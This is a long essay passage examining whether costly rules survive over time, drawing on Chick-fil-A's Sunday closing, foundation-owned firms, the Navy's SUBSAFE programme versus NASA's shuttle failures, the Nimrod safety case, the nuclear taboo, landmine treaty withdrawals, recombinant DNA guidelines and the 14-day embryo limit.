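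Both figures rest on the assumption that people who can't buy a sandwich on Sunday don't buy one at all. 11Alive's *Chick-fil-A could gain more than $1 billion in additional sales* raises the possibility that regular customers come on Saturday or Monday instead. If half of them did, the loss would fall by half. Both figures also measure sales rather than profits, and most of a restaurant's sales go on food, wages and rent. Dan Cathy, the founder's son, told an Atlanta television station that rested staff work with more enthusiasm and that this "more than offsets" the closed day, ChristianHeadlines reported, though he admitted that the claim defies accountants' logic. If he's right, closing on Sunday costs the company nothing overall, so the case tells us as little about costly rules as the loyalty of Hewlett-Packard's staff did.

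Chick-fil-A's Sunday closing has little formal protection. CBN's *The Chick-fil-A Covenant* describes a written covenant in which the Cathy family promised not to open on Sundays and never to sell shares to the public. Much of the text concerns prayer and family duties, and nobody outside the family appears able to enforce it. The promise to stay private may matter more than the one about Sundays, since it keeps out shareholders who would ask what closing that day costs.

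The Sunday rule's hardest test on record came in 1982. Rival chains had started selling chicken sandwiches, the price of chicken breasts had risen, and Chick-fil-A had just moved into a $10 million headquarters. With sales falling, Cathy and his executive committee wrote a corporate purpose, which begins "To glorify God", according to the New Georgia Encyclopedia. The company added chicken nuggets to its menu that year but stayed closed on Sundays.

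The company has kept the rule since Cathy died in 2014, first under his son and then under his grandson, and its restaurants now sell more than $20 billion of food a year. It makes informal exceptions in disasters but has not extended them to ordinary business. It even kept the rule at its outlet in the stadium of the Atlanta Falcons, an American football team that plays mostly on Sundays. Restaurant Business calculated that this costs less than it seems to, because the outlet opens for about 100 events a year and the Falcons would play at most a dozen games there. But many people see the closed counter at a football game, and Ruttan expected visible sacrifices of this kind to keep a value from sounding like marketing.

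### What happens to firms that foundations own

Foundation-owned firms are especially common in Denmark, where official registers let researchers find nearly all of them. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018), in *Industrial foundations as long-term owners*, followed 394 of these firms from 2003 to 2012. They estimated that a foundation-owned firm had a 30% chance of surviving past age 40, compared with 10% for other firms.

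Much of that gap could arise even if foundations did nothing to help firms survive. A founder typically hands over a company about thirty years after starting it, so a firm that fails in its fifth year never becomes foundation-owned. Suppose a thousand firms start together and 5% of the survivors close each year. After thirty years about 215 are left, and half of their founders give the shares to a foundation. Ten years later, 60% of those foundation-owned firms are still open, compared with 7% of the rest of the original thousand, although every firm faced the same risk throughout.

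Thomsen and his colleagues knew of this problem and looked separately at firms that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, about 80% of the ordinary firms had gone, but only 30% of the foundation-owned ones. At a constant risk, that would mean closing rates of about 5.2% and 1.2% a year. This comparison is fairer, although a firm whose founder waited until its fiftieth year to transfer it to a foundation still had to survive to fifty.

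Among firms of similar size, industry and profitability, the odds that a foundation-owned firm would close or disappear in a merger in a given year were about 36% lower than for other firms, a much smaller difference than appears in the survival curves. The odds were about 29% lower than for family firms, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out no difference, so it remains unclear whether a foundation protects a company any better than a founder's heirs do.

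One result bears on Turgot's complaint that a foundation's inspectors are as idle as the people they inspect. Foundation-owned firms replaced their managers less often than other firms, but a loss increased the likelihood of a manager leaving by more than it did at other firms. This difference was not clear among large firms. Still, foundation boards with no money of their own at stake did not simply leave failing managers in place.

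The evidence on profits is mixed. *The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies* (Børsting, Kühn and colleagues, 2014), a working draft, compared Danish firms between 2000 and 2012. Foundation-owned firms earned 1.9% a year on their assets, compared with 3.0% for other firms, and their sales grew by 4.8%, compared with 6.7%. However, their earnings were steadier, and the difference in returns disappeared after adjusting for risk. Large foundation-owned firms did better than comparable firms, while small ones did worse.

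Schröder and Thomsen (2025), in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance*, found the opposite among listed companies from more than 40 countries. They matched each foundation-owned company with others of similar size in the same industry, which gave them 296 companies between 2001 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more on their assets. Since listed companies are mostly large, this fits the Danish finding about size but is less useful to a founder with a small workshop.

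Schröder and Thomsen acknowledge that a founder with a thriving company has more reason to create a foundation than one whose company is failing. They reply that the foundations had held their shares for 44 years on average, that no founder could foresee profits that far ahead, and that unusual profits tend to disappear within about five years. These points are reasonable, but the 44-year average covers only foundations that had kept their companies. If the Hershey Trust had sold in 2002, it would have dropped out of the later years of such a sample, and any trust that sold before 2001 was never in it. Schröder and Thomsen claim only that foundation ownership competes well where founders choose it, not that it is inherently better. Several foundations that own companies, including the Carlsberg Foundation, helped to pay for the research, which is a reason for others to repeat it.

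These studies measure how long companies last and what they earn, but not whether they kept their founders' other rules. Foundation-owned companies in the international sample were more likely to publish a purpose beyond profit, but any company that wanted to please its owner might do the same. They also appeared to cut fewer jobs in the 2008 financial crisis, which is closer to the promise in the toxin puzzle never to dismiss anyone in a slump, but that estimate was statistically weak. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a broad review, calls this form of ownership financially sustainable but warns that it needs good governance, which "cannot be taken for granted".

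### Fading belief and weak devices

Hershey comes closest to a rule that outlived the conviction behind it. If Judge Morgan was right, the trustees had stopped caring about the founder's purpose. Ten of the seventeen voted to keep the company, but only after a court had intervened. An official with the legal right to object stopped the sale because he wanted to protect jobs in the town, and he may have wanted votes too. He didn't need to share Milton Hershey's beliefs. This is strong evidence for the second position. It also illustrates the third, because the school may have been poorer without the sale.

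At Ben & Jerry's, the people protecting the mission still believed in it, and some were willing to go to court over it. They had a contract, but their conviction did not make up for their weak legal position. The owner could change the composition of their board, and a judge found that they had no right to bring most of their claims. The Birmingham Friends were equally sincere, but they had authority only within their own meeting. In both cases, somebody else owned the business that the rule was supposed to restrain.

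Chick-fil-A's family has both the belief and the shares, so belief alone does not explain nearly eighty years of closed Sundays. Because the company is private, no bidder or outside shareholder has been able to make the family choose between its belief and its shares in three generations. The Cadburys and Rowntrees were also devout owners, but their old rules ended more because their successors lost control of the companies than because they voted the rules down.

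A family can keep its shares and still lose the belief behind a rule. If a later generation of Cathys cares less about the Sabbath, their grandparents' promise will be the only thing stopping them from opening on Sundays for an extra billion dollars of sales, and no attorney general will go to court to enforce it.

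## Do safety rules survive years without accidents? Submarines and spacecraft

The Cathys can see what they give up every Sunday and can say why. A safety rule is harder to value because people notice the burden whenever they follow it but never see the accidents it prevents.

Suppose a shipyard inspects every pipe joint in the vessels it repairs. Without the inspections a pipe would burst at sea about once in ten years, and with them about once in a hundred. Ten years pass without a burst. That is 90% likely if the inspections are working and certain if the joints were always sound, so the managers can't tell from the record which is true. If they stop inspecting and the danger is real, the next five years still have a 59% chance of passing without a burst, and each quiet year will make the inspections look more like a waste of money. According to the erosion argument, successors who have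 never seen the harm lose their reason to keep the rule, and a safety rule that works keeps them from seeing the harm by preventing it.

### Drift under pressure

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society*, explained how a workplace can become dangerous without anyone deciding to make it so. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three edges. Past one edge the firm goes bankrupt, past another the staff have more work than they will accept, and past the third the job is unsafe. People keep trying small variations in how they work, which he compared to the random movement of gas molecules. Because managers push for lower costs and workers look for less effort, the way people work moves towards the third edge over time.

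Dangerous plants usually have several defences, so skipping one has no visible effect. Suppose ten dangerous faults occur each year, and four independent checks each catch nine faults in ten. One fault in 10,000 gets past all four, so an accident happens about once every thousand years. If one department drops its check to save time, an accident happens about once every hundred years, and if another department drops a second check, about once every ten. Neither department sees any difference, and each may be unaware of what the other has done. Rasmussen found this pattern in the 1987 capsizing of a car ferry at Zeebrugge in Belgium. The people responsible for the ship's design, cargo, passenger numbers and timetable had each been saving time or money in their own area.

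Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could counter this drift, but only for as long as they continued. Widening the safety margin might not help, because people adapt and use it up. He preferred to show staff where the limits of safe operation were and let them practise working near them. If he is right, a rule's survival depends less on its original justification than on whether someone counters the drift every year.

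### The loss of the Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's account in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*. Nobody knows the exact cause. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, inspectors tested 145 of them with ultrasound, on condition that the tests didn't delay the ship. About 14% of those tested were substandard, which suggests that more than 400 of the 3,000 were.

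The Navy believes at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. Salt spray short-circuited electrical equipment, the reactor shut down, and the submarine lost propulsion. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice had probably blocked the pipes. The shipyard had evidence of the weakness before the submarine sailed, but the schedule had limited the investigation.

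Within two months the Navy set up its Submarine Safety Program (SUBSAFE). It covers only what keeps the sea out and what allows a flooding submarine to recover, while other programmes deal with fire, weapons and the reactor. This narrow scope may have helped SUBSAFE avoid safety clutter.

Before a new or overhauled submarine can operate without restrictions, the Navy must certify its design, materials, fabrication and testing. Workers sign a record of each job on a critical part, such as a weld or a pressure test. The Navy calls these records objective quality evidence and won't certify work without them, however well it was done. Anyone who later opens a critical system must sign for the repair, and crews and shipyards inspect the most important parts at fixed intervals.

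Three separate offices control certification. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and meeting the requirements. A technical authority sets the engineering requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality office runs the programme and audits the work. Each can halt a certification until the others have dealt with its objection, so a manager who wants a submarine at sea can't decide alone that testing 145 joints is enough.

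The auditors check a sample of the work on each submarine before its sea trials, and they examine every organisation that does SUBSAFE work, including the Navy's own headquarters. Duryea's *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture* lists further inspections and audits by local government overseers. Many designers and senior managers go to sea on the trials, so they bear some of the consequences of their decisions, as monks do when they vote to keep their own poverty.

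Every year the staff also attend training about the loss of the Thresher. They watch a video about it and listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing, while the trainers remind them that people were dying as it happened.

### The record, and the slippage

Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more in the forty years before Sullivan testified. It lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had not certified her under SUBSAFE, which was then almost five years old. Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have prevented. The Navy has an interest in that conclusion, and the cause is still disputed, but even if the Scorpion counts against the programme, losses fell sharply.

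The old average may exaggerate SUBSAFE's effect, since it includes the primitive submarines of 1915. Rear Admiral Clarke Orzalli, who chaired the programme's oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, wrote that the Navy had lost no certified submarine in SUBSAFE's first fifty years. If better design alone had cut losses to one every twenty years, the chance of fifty years without a loss would have been only 8%. The programme therefore probably helped, though nobody can say by how much.

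The Navy's own reviews found that it had not followed the rule consistently. In 1984 the command in charge of submarine engineering ordered an evaluation of the whole programme, and in 1985 it made the safety and quality office independent. That office's audits found discrepancies, and several critical components failed. A group of senior engineers then visited the places where SUBSAFE work was done. According to Sullivan, they found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had begun to treat standards as goals. This was just over twenty years, roughly a generation, after the Thresher sank.

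Sullivan did not say when the yearly training began, so the slippage may have happened before it or despite it. But the Navy noticed the problem without losing a submarine. It ordered its evaluation before the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed in January 1986, though Sullivan said the shuttle's loss added urgency.

### How NASA got used to damage

Rubber O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between sections of the shuttle's solid-fuel boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that managers at NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, first failed to recognise that the joint was faulty, then failed to fix it, and finally accepted the risk. In December 1982 NASA gave the O-rings its most serious rating, the one used for parts with no back-up whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985 officials placed a constraint on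 launches after finding erosion of a secondary ring, which meant that the primary seal had failed. Managers then formally waived the constraint for each flight. On 28 January 1986, after a freezing night, a joint failed during launch and all seven of Challenger's crew died.

The American sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find misconduct, but when she examined the three most controversial rule violations in the Commission's report, she found that the managers had acted "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). She called what had happened the normalisation of deviance, which NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) describes as a gradual process in which people redefine an anomaly as normal. The original design did not allow for eroded seals. Once a damaged seal had held and engineers had judged the damage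 acceptable, they compared the next damaged seal with that one instead of with the design. The reviews still followed the required procedures, but the damage that passed them got worse.

A run of successful flights was weak evidence that the damage was harmless. Challenger exploded on the 25th shuttle flight. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 risk of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 would all succeed.

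Seventeen years later, NASA lost Columbia in a similar way. Pieces of insulating foam had been breaking off the external fuel tank and hitting shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard this as a maintenance problem. In late 2002 a large piece came off during mission STS-112. Managers kept launching shuttles, partly to deliver a section of the International Space Station by a date that the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called an artificial requirement. In January 2003 foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted images of the damage, but managers saw no need for them. Columbia broke up as it returned on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

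After the Challenger accident, NASA created a headquarters safety office to strengthen safety oversight, but the office's head had no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere. Those staff got most of their funding from the projects they were supposed to check, and this continued after a government audit criticised it in 1990. From 1996 NASA gave much of the shuttle work to a single contractor, and it later cut mandatory inspection points by more than half. In 1999 an independent team warned that managers were using past success to justify greater risk.

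### The Board's comparison

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compared NASA with SUBSAFE and with Naval Reactors, the body that runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion. NASA's requirements were as clearly written as SUBSAFE's, but managers could waive them more easily. The shuttle programme controlled both its engineering and its safety staff, and its manager had to balance safety against cost and schedule. The Board described SUBSAFE as "relatively immune to budget pressures". The director of Naval Reactors is appointed for at least eight years, and the organisation records the reason for every technical requirement, so its engineers should always be able to find out why a requirement exists.

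The two organisations also differed in how they taught staff about past accidents. From 1996 Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 people about NASA's Challenger accident. The Board found that NASA had not used any of its own accidents to train new engineers or future managers, although before Columbia it had lost three astronauts in a ground fire in 1967 and seven people on Challenger. Having suffered a disaster doesn't seem to preserve a rule unless someone keeps teaching new staff about it.

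The Board made this comparison knowing which organisation had just failed, a weakness Rosenzweig also found in studies of successful companies. The review of SUBSAFE in the 1980s had described complacency and soft standards much like NASA's. If a certified submarine had sunk in 1985, investigators might well have called the Navy's safety culture broken too. The Navy's record may be partly due to luck, which gave its reviewers time to act.

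The Board also pointed to the Aerospace Corporation, which independently checks rockets for the US Air Force. The Board reported a failure rate of 2.9% for launches with such checks and 14.6% for commercial launches. The two groups of launches may have used different rockets and satellites, so the difference in failure rates doesn't measure the effect of the checks alone.

NASA already knew about SUBSAFE. According to NASA's *NNBE Progress Report* (2003), a joint team with the Navy began work in August 2002 and finished its interim report on SUBSAFE that December, a few weeks before Columbia's last launch. NASA was slow to learn even after the accident. In comments SpaceRef published before shuttle flights resumed, observers wrote that NASA's leaders had concentrated on the 15 changes required before flights could resume and neglected the organisational faults that investigators kept finding.

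### A safety case that became paperwork

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had reached a hot pipe in a part of the aircraft with no fire suppression system. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who investigated for the government, reported in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the design flaws dated back as far as 1969 and that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he described this using Vaughan's phrase, "normalisation of deviance".

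From 2002, British regulations required a safety case for military aircraft, a document that identifies the hazards and explains how to control them. BAE Systems, which manufactured the Nimrod, spent about four years preparing the aircraft's safety case with a team at the Ministry of Defence. According to Haddon-Cave, BAE charged several hundred thousand pounds. According to the summary in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, most of those involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. BAE left 40% of the hazards open, including the one that caused the fire, and didn't tell its customer how many remained. The ministry's team then rated that hazard tolerable. QinetiQ, a defence company acting as independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

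The Nimrod's safety case was meant to find dangers that thirty years of flying had not revealed, but it used those years as evidence that the aircraft was safe. Meanwhile, the ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut costs by 20% in five years, which fits Rasmussen's account of drift.

SUBSAFE also relies on paperwork, so paperwork alone can't have been the problem. A SUBSAFE record describes one job on one part, and an auditor can compare it with the part. The Nimrod's safety case was meant to show that the whole aircraft was safe. The people who flew and repaired the aircraft had no say in writing the document, and few of them knew it existed. Haddon-Cave still considered safety cases invaluable when properly used. He recommended shorter ones, written within the services with a major role for crews and engineers, and wanted to rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start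 by assuming that an aircraft was safe.

### What kept the Navy's rule

The Navy defends SUBSAFE entirely by its results, but its officers speak of the programme as something they owe the dead. Eccles (2013) gave the talk *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy* on the fiftieth anniversary of the Thresher's sinking. He began by telling his audience that the submarine had sunk at that same hour, and he named responsibility and duty as parts of a safety culture. Orzalli called SUBSAFE the legacy of those lost on the Thresher. An engineer who thinks this way would see skipping a test as letting down the 129 people who died, as well as slightly increasing a risk.

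This suggests that an instrumental reason can have much of the force of a non-instrumental one. The training supplies evidence for the rule that years without accidents do not, because an engineer who has heard the recording knows what the rule is for. Nobody has to feign reverence for the rule just because reverence is useful, since the grief is real and the people who died were killed by what the rule prevents.

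The Navy has changed the details of the rule despite this obligation. It changed the requirements 37 times in the first 11 years, and later revised the list of critical parts as submarines became better at recovering from flooding. It allows exceptions when the technical authority judges the risk acceptable. If someone built a submarine that could not flood, the Navy would presumably stop certifying its pipes and still honour the Thresher's crew. People who think a rule should end when its reason does could accept this arrangement, because the staff feel bound to the rule's purpose but can change how they achieve it.

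Feeling alone did not keep the rule, though. People became complacent in the 1980s, and it took audits and a review by senior engineers to expose how far standards had slipped. The Columbia Board trusted organisational structure more than memory, and Warwick quotes its view that "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone would not keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. Its chairman, Harold Gehman, told Congress that NASA needed a process that would still work once cost and schedule pressures returned, according to SpaceNews. In Raz's terms, SUBSAFE builds an exclusionary reason into the organisation, because the person who decides on exceptions has no schedule to meet, even if the programme manager does.

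The Navy may also have found it easier than a company would to keep its safety rules. It is the only customer for American nuclear submarines, so no buyer can go to a cheaper yard that skips the tests. It earns no revenue that a rival could take, although it competed militarily with the Soviet navy during the Cold War. But NASA was also a government agency, with no rival selling shuttle flights to its main customer, and its rules still drifted. A lack of commercial competition may help preserve a safety rule, but it can't be enough on its own.

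Funding is a more convincing rival explanation. NASA's shuttle managers worked under tight budgets for years, while SUBSAFE was better protected, partly because the programme separates control of money from technical decisions. The Navy's budget was not entirely steady either. Sullivan told Congress that his command had hired more than 1,000 engineers after 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that continuing cuts made him doubt whether it could supervise submarine work adequately in future. He did not give SUBSAFE's annual cost, so it is hard to judge how much financial pressure the programme has withstood.

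The Navy could also obey its rule in part, by sending uncertified submarines to sea but restricting how deep they could dive. NASA's managers had to either launch a shuttle or leave it on the ground. A rule puts less pressure on the people who enforce it if it lets work continue under limits.

No certified submarine had sunk by 2013, ten years after Sullivan's warning about staff cuts. This is only weak evidence that the cuts were safe, because even if they had raised the risk to an average of one loss every thirty years, there would have been a 71% chance of no losses in those ten years.

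## Do bans on weapons and research hold? Nuclear arms, landmines, gene splicing and embryos

The US Navy could certify its submarines whether or not the Soviet navy did the same. Governments that give up a weapon and scientists who give up an experiment have to worry more about their rivals, because an enemy may keep the weapon and another laboratory may publish the result. No higher authority can make governments keep their promises to each other. Restraints on nuclear weapons, landmines, gene splicing and embryo research differ in their justifications, in who could change them, and in what happened once they became burdensome.

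### The nuclear taboo

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945. Governments have since built more than 100,000 nuclear warheads, and nobody has used one in war. The usual explanation is deterrence, meaning that each nuclear power holds back because another could retaliate. That reason is instrumental, and it should not apply against an enemy that can't retaliate.

In *The Nuclear Taboo* (1999), the American political scientist Nina Tannenwald calls deterrence "either wrong or incomplete" as an explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. She compares American decisions in 1945 with those in the Korean, Vietnam and Gulf wars. Neither North Vietnam nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, yet the United States used none of its thousands against either, and accepted defeat in Vietnam. She allows that luck played a part, but argues that leaders also came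 to regard using the bomb as wrong. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* she writes that its use has become "practically unthinkable", and attributes this to a worldwide protest movement, Cold War power politics and pressure from countries without nuclear weapons. A defender of deterrence can reply that North Vietnam had two nuclear-armed allies, China and the Soviet Union.

Leaders did not always find the use of nuclear weapons unthinkable. In 1955 President Eisenhower told reporters that he saw no reason not to use atomic weapons as one would use a bullet. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), a review essay, his administration seriously considered using them to end the Korean War. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, President Kennedy's advisers gave him a plan whose last stage was general nuclear war. This is consistent with Tannenwald's account, since she thinks the taboo grew gradually. But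 then calculation, or luck, must explain much of the early restraint.

Tannenwald needs evidence of what officials thought, because if the only sign of a taboo were that nobody had used the bomb since 1945, the theory would be true by definition, as Selznick's was in danger of being. Colin Powell, the most senior American officer during the 1991 Gulf War, wrote in his memoirs that he had his staff work out what a nuclear attack on Iraqi troops would require. They found that damaging a single dispersed division would have taken a considerable number of weapons. The result unnerved him, and he had the analysis destroyed. He would have had little reason to do so if he was only calculating, unless he expected other people to be appalled. But a taboo might have kept him from ordering the study at all.

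No treaty that any nuclear power has joined forbids all use of nuclear weapons, and an American president can order a strike without anyone's consent. If conviction prevents their use, it does so with little help from commitment devices. But a president who cared only about results would also have a reason to hold back, because the United States has the strongest conventional forces in the world and would lose much of that advantage if its example led other countries to use nuclear weapons. In the repeated-game condition, b would be the yearly benefit of living in a world where nobody uses them, and few one-off gains would exceed what a president stood to lose.

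### What Americans accept in surveys

People who hold a taboo should not easily change their minds about what is wrong when the costs and benefits change, according to Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011). In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) varied the benefits of using nuclear weapons. They asked Americans to imagine that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb at a remote laboratory, which the United States could destroy with either conventional or nuclear missiles. When both kinds were equally likely to succeed, fewer than one person in five preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike was only half as likely to succeed, about half did. Most of those who still preferred conventional missiles did so because first use would set a dangerous precedent, and fewer did so out of moral aversion, according to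 Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Where Is the Nuclear Taboo* (2011).

Over the years Americans had become less likely to tell pollsters that the bombing of Hiroshima was right, but no pollster had given them the choice that President Truman believed he faced. Sagan and Valentino (2017) recreated that choice in July 2015 for *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*. A representative sample read a news story in which Iran attacked an American warship, Congress declared war, and the president could either send troops to march on Tehran or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city (Stanford News, 2017). The invasion would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

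Sagan later said in a talk, reported by The Harvard Crimson (2017), that about 60% supported the bombing when it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and almost 60% approved when it would kill two million. The number of civilians killed for each soldier saved had risen from five to a hundred, but approval had hardly changed. The story weighed civilian lives against soldiers' lives instead of money, a reframing that also made people more tolerant in Tetlock's hospital experiment. War on the Rocks' *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War* concludes that the results should not reassure anyone who expects the public to restrain a warlike president.

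One reply is that the norm against using nuclear weapons has never depended on the public. Lawyers, Guns & Money points to a gap between ordinary Americans and their leaders. In 2011 almost nobody in either party in Washington talked seriously about using nuclear weapons in a preventive war against Iran, whereas fifty years earlier some policymakers had thought preventive nuclear war a good option. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticises the survey research on theoretical grounds. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the researchers used invented scenarios without real political stakes or context.

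The surveys count against the claim that most Americans hold a taboo in the strict sense. They are weaker evidence about leaders, because a taboo may work mainly by keeping an option off the agenda, and the researchers had already put a nuclear strike on the agenda by writing it into the news story. Public approval hardly matters when nobody around a president proposes a strike. But if a president did propose one, the surveys suggest that voters would not stop him, and the norm would depend on his advisers and on foreign governments. Schwartz (2024) quotes an American policy paper from the early Cold War that predicted the public would rally behind a nuclear war with the Soviet Union, but that more people abroad, particularly in Western Europe, would doubt that it was just.

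The newest experiments make public opinion look less predictable. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports on online surveys, run since 2019, that varied the Iranian scenario. The researchers found "no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war" and say that much depends on context and the person. They warn against assuming that leaders in a deep crisis would avoid using nuclear weapons.

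Eighty-one years without nuclear weapons being used is also limited evidence that the yearly risk has been very low. If the risk had been 1% every year, there would still have been a 44% chance of no use from 1945 to 2026.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines can kill farmers and children for decades after a war ends. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bars its members from producing, using, storing or transferring mines that a victim sets off (Abramson, 2026, *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*). Governments defended the ban on humanitarian grounds, mainly the number of civilians whom mines killed or maimed, which is an instrumental argument. Campaigners also made a non-instrumental argument, that a weapon that harms soldiers and children indiscriminately is wrong whatever its military value.

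The Ottawa Convention's ban on landmines became a burden for Russia's neighbours when Russia, which has never joined, invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal in December 2025. According to Brussels Signal (2025), Finland's withdrawal was due to take effect on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February, and Lithuania planned to start producing mines in cooperation with Finland. Counter-IED Report's *Finland's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* notes that Poland's exit became official in February. Abramson calls these the most exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Ukraine also said it intended to leave, but according to StratPost's *Finland Exits Ottawa Anti-Landmines Treaty* it had taken no formal steps by early 2026.

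Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025) reported that all five governments cited the growing military danger from Russia. None had to argue that mines had become harmless to civilians. The Finnish foreign ministry's *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) promised continued support for the convention's humanitarian goals. As with the newspaper whose advertisers have grown, the reason for Finland's rule still holds, but keeping it now means giving up more. Finland and Poland had joined only in 2012, when a large war in Europe seemed unlikely, and neither kept the rule for a generation.

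Defense Magazine's *The Baltics Exit the Ottawa Treaty* (2026) asks whether such norms suit a conflict in which one of the main parties systematically breaks the rules. Norway, which also borders Russia, is a partial counterexample because it said in 2025 that it would stay in the treaty. Norway helped to create the treaty and hosted the talks that produced its text, so its attachment may have been stronger. Its border with Russia is also short and lies in the Arctic, which makes the ban easier to keep.

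The convention includes a commitment device that may have hastened the exits. A member must explain its reasons for leaving and wait six months. If it is at war when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. The gold standard, by contrast, deliberately let governments suspend payments in wartime.

Suppose, with invented figures, that having mines would spare a country 50 units of harm in an invasion, and that leaving the convention would do 3 units of harm to its reputation and to civilians. The country can't leave once the invasion has started, so it has to decide beforehand, and it does better to leave once it thinks an invasion is more than 3/50, or 6%, likely. If it could suspend the ban during a war, and could get mines in time, it would have no reason to leave in peacetime. But armies lay mines mostly in wartime, so a wartime escape clause would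 have removed most of the ban's effect.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA or gene splicing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes their fear that genes for drug resistance or cancer might cross from one species to another and escape from the laboratory. Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll published a letter raising concerns after they took part in a scientific meeting in June 1973. The biochemist Paul Berg then led a committee of molecular biologists and biochemists, which met in April 1974. According to *Asilomar Conference*, the committee asked for a temporary moratorium on the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency.

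Researchers gave up experiments that could have made their careers, though nobody could have punished them for continuing. But the moratorium was short. In February 1975 a conference at Asilomar, California, proposed that research go ahead with safeguards matched to the risk of each experiment, according to the National Academies. In June 1976 the NIH issued guidelines, which bound the laboratories it funded.

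The reason for the guidelines was entirely instrumental, and researchers tested it. At a meeting in 1977, specialists concluded that *E. coli* K-12, the weakened strain of bacteria that most laboratories used, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. Government scientists also tried to produce the harm deliberately, by putting DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice into these bacteria and exposing mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. These findings are better evidence of safety than a few years without accidents, which misled NASA's managers about the shuttle's seals.

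The first guidelines had no procedure for revision, so a proposal to relax them could look like a proposal to break them. The NIH added one in a major revision in December 1978. The advisory committee discussed each proposal and any public comments in open session, and then the director of the NIH decided (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The NIH also added 14 members to the committee, six of them non-biologists. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the physical containment requirements for many experiments with K-12, which about 80% of all studies used. Further changes came every few months.

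By the early 1980s the NIH had removed most of the burden by ending strict containment for experiments that had proved safe. The delay to research was probably no more than two or three years. This is a good example of dropping a rule when the reason for it no longer holds, as the third position recommends. The guidelines themselves survive, and University of Mary Washington's *Projects Involving Recombinant DNA* still refers the university's researchers to them.

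Biologists proposed the rules, and biologists who wanted to do the experiments helped to relax them, which may concern people who distrust self-regulation. Some also wanted to sell the results, and the 2025 history describes a tension between safety and commercial ambition. Congress considered extending the rules to private companies but passed no law, though many companies voluntarily submitted their work for approval. Open meetings and outside members reduced the risk of a biased decision. A better check on the decision to relax the rules is that laboratories have since done enormous numbers of these experiments, and the feared epidemic has not happened.

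### The 14-day limit on embryo research

In 1984 a British committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock recommended that nobody keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Parliament made this law in 1990. According to HFEA, Britain's fertility regulator, the limit falls earlier if the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the start of the body's organisation, appears first. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* adds that around this point an embryo can no longer split into twins. Someone who thinks moral status requires an individual may therefore see a reason to draw the line there.

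Warnock defended having a limit more than she defended the number 14. She admitted that the number was arbitrary in a sense, though the committee had not chosen it at random. She thought a clear limit was necessary because "everyone can count up to 14", as BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* quotes her, and everyone can keep and inspect records. The law combines a non-instrumental belief, that human embryos deserve some respect, with an instrumental case for a precise number. There would be no need for a limit without that belief, but the belief doesn't explain why the limit should stay at 14 days.

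For its first 26 years, the 14-day limit on growing human embryos barely restricted scientists, because they could keep embryos alive for only a few days. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew embryos for 12 to 13 days and destroyed them before the limit. In a commentary that The Verge Today quotes, three supporters of the research wrote that the rule had been effective "partly because it has been technologically challenging to break it". Those 26 years are therefore weak evidence of what makes a costly rule last.

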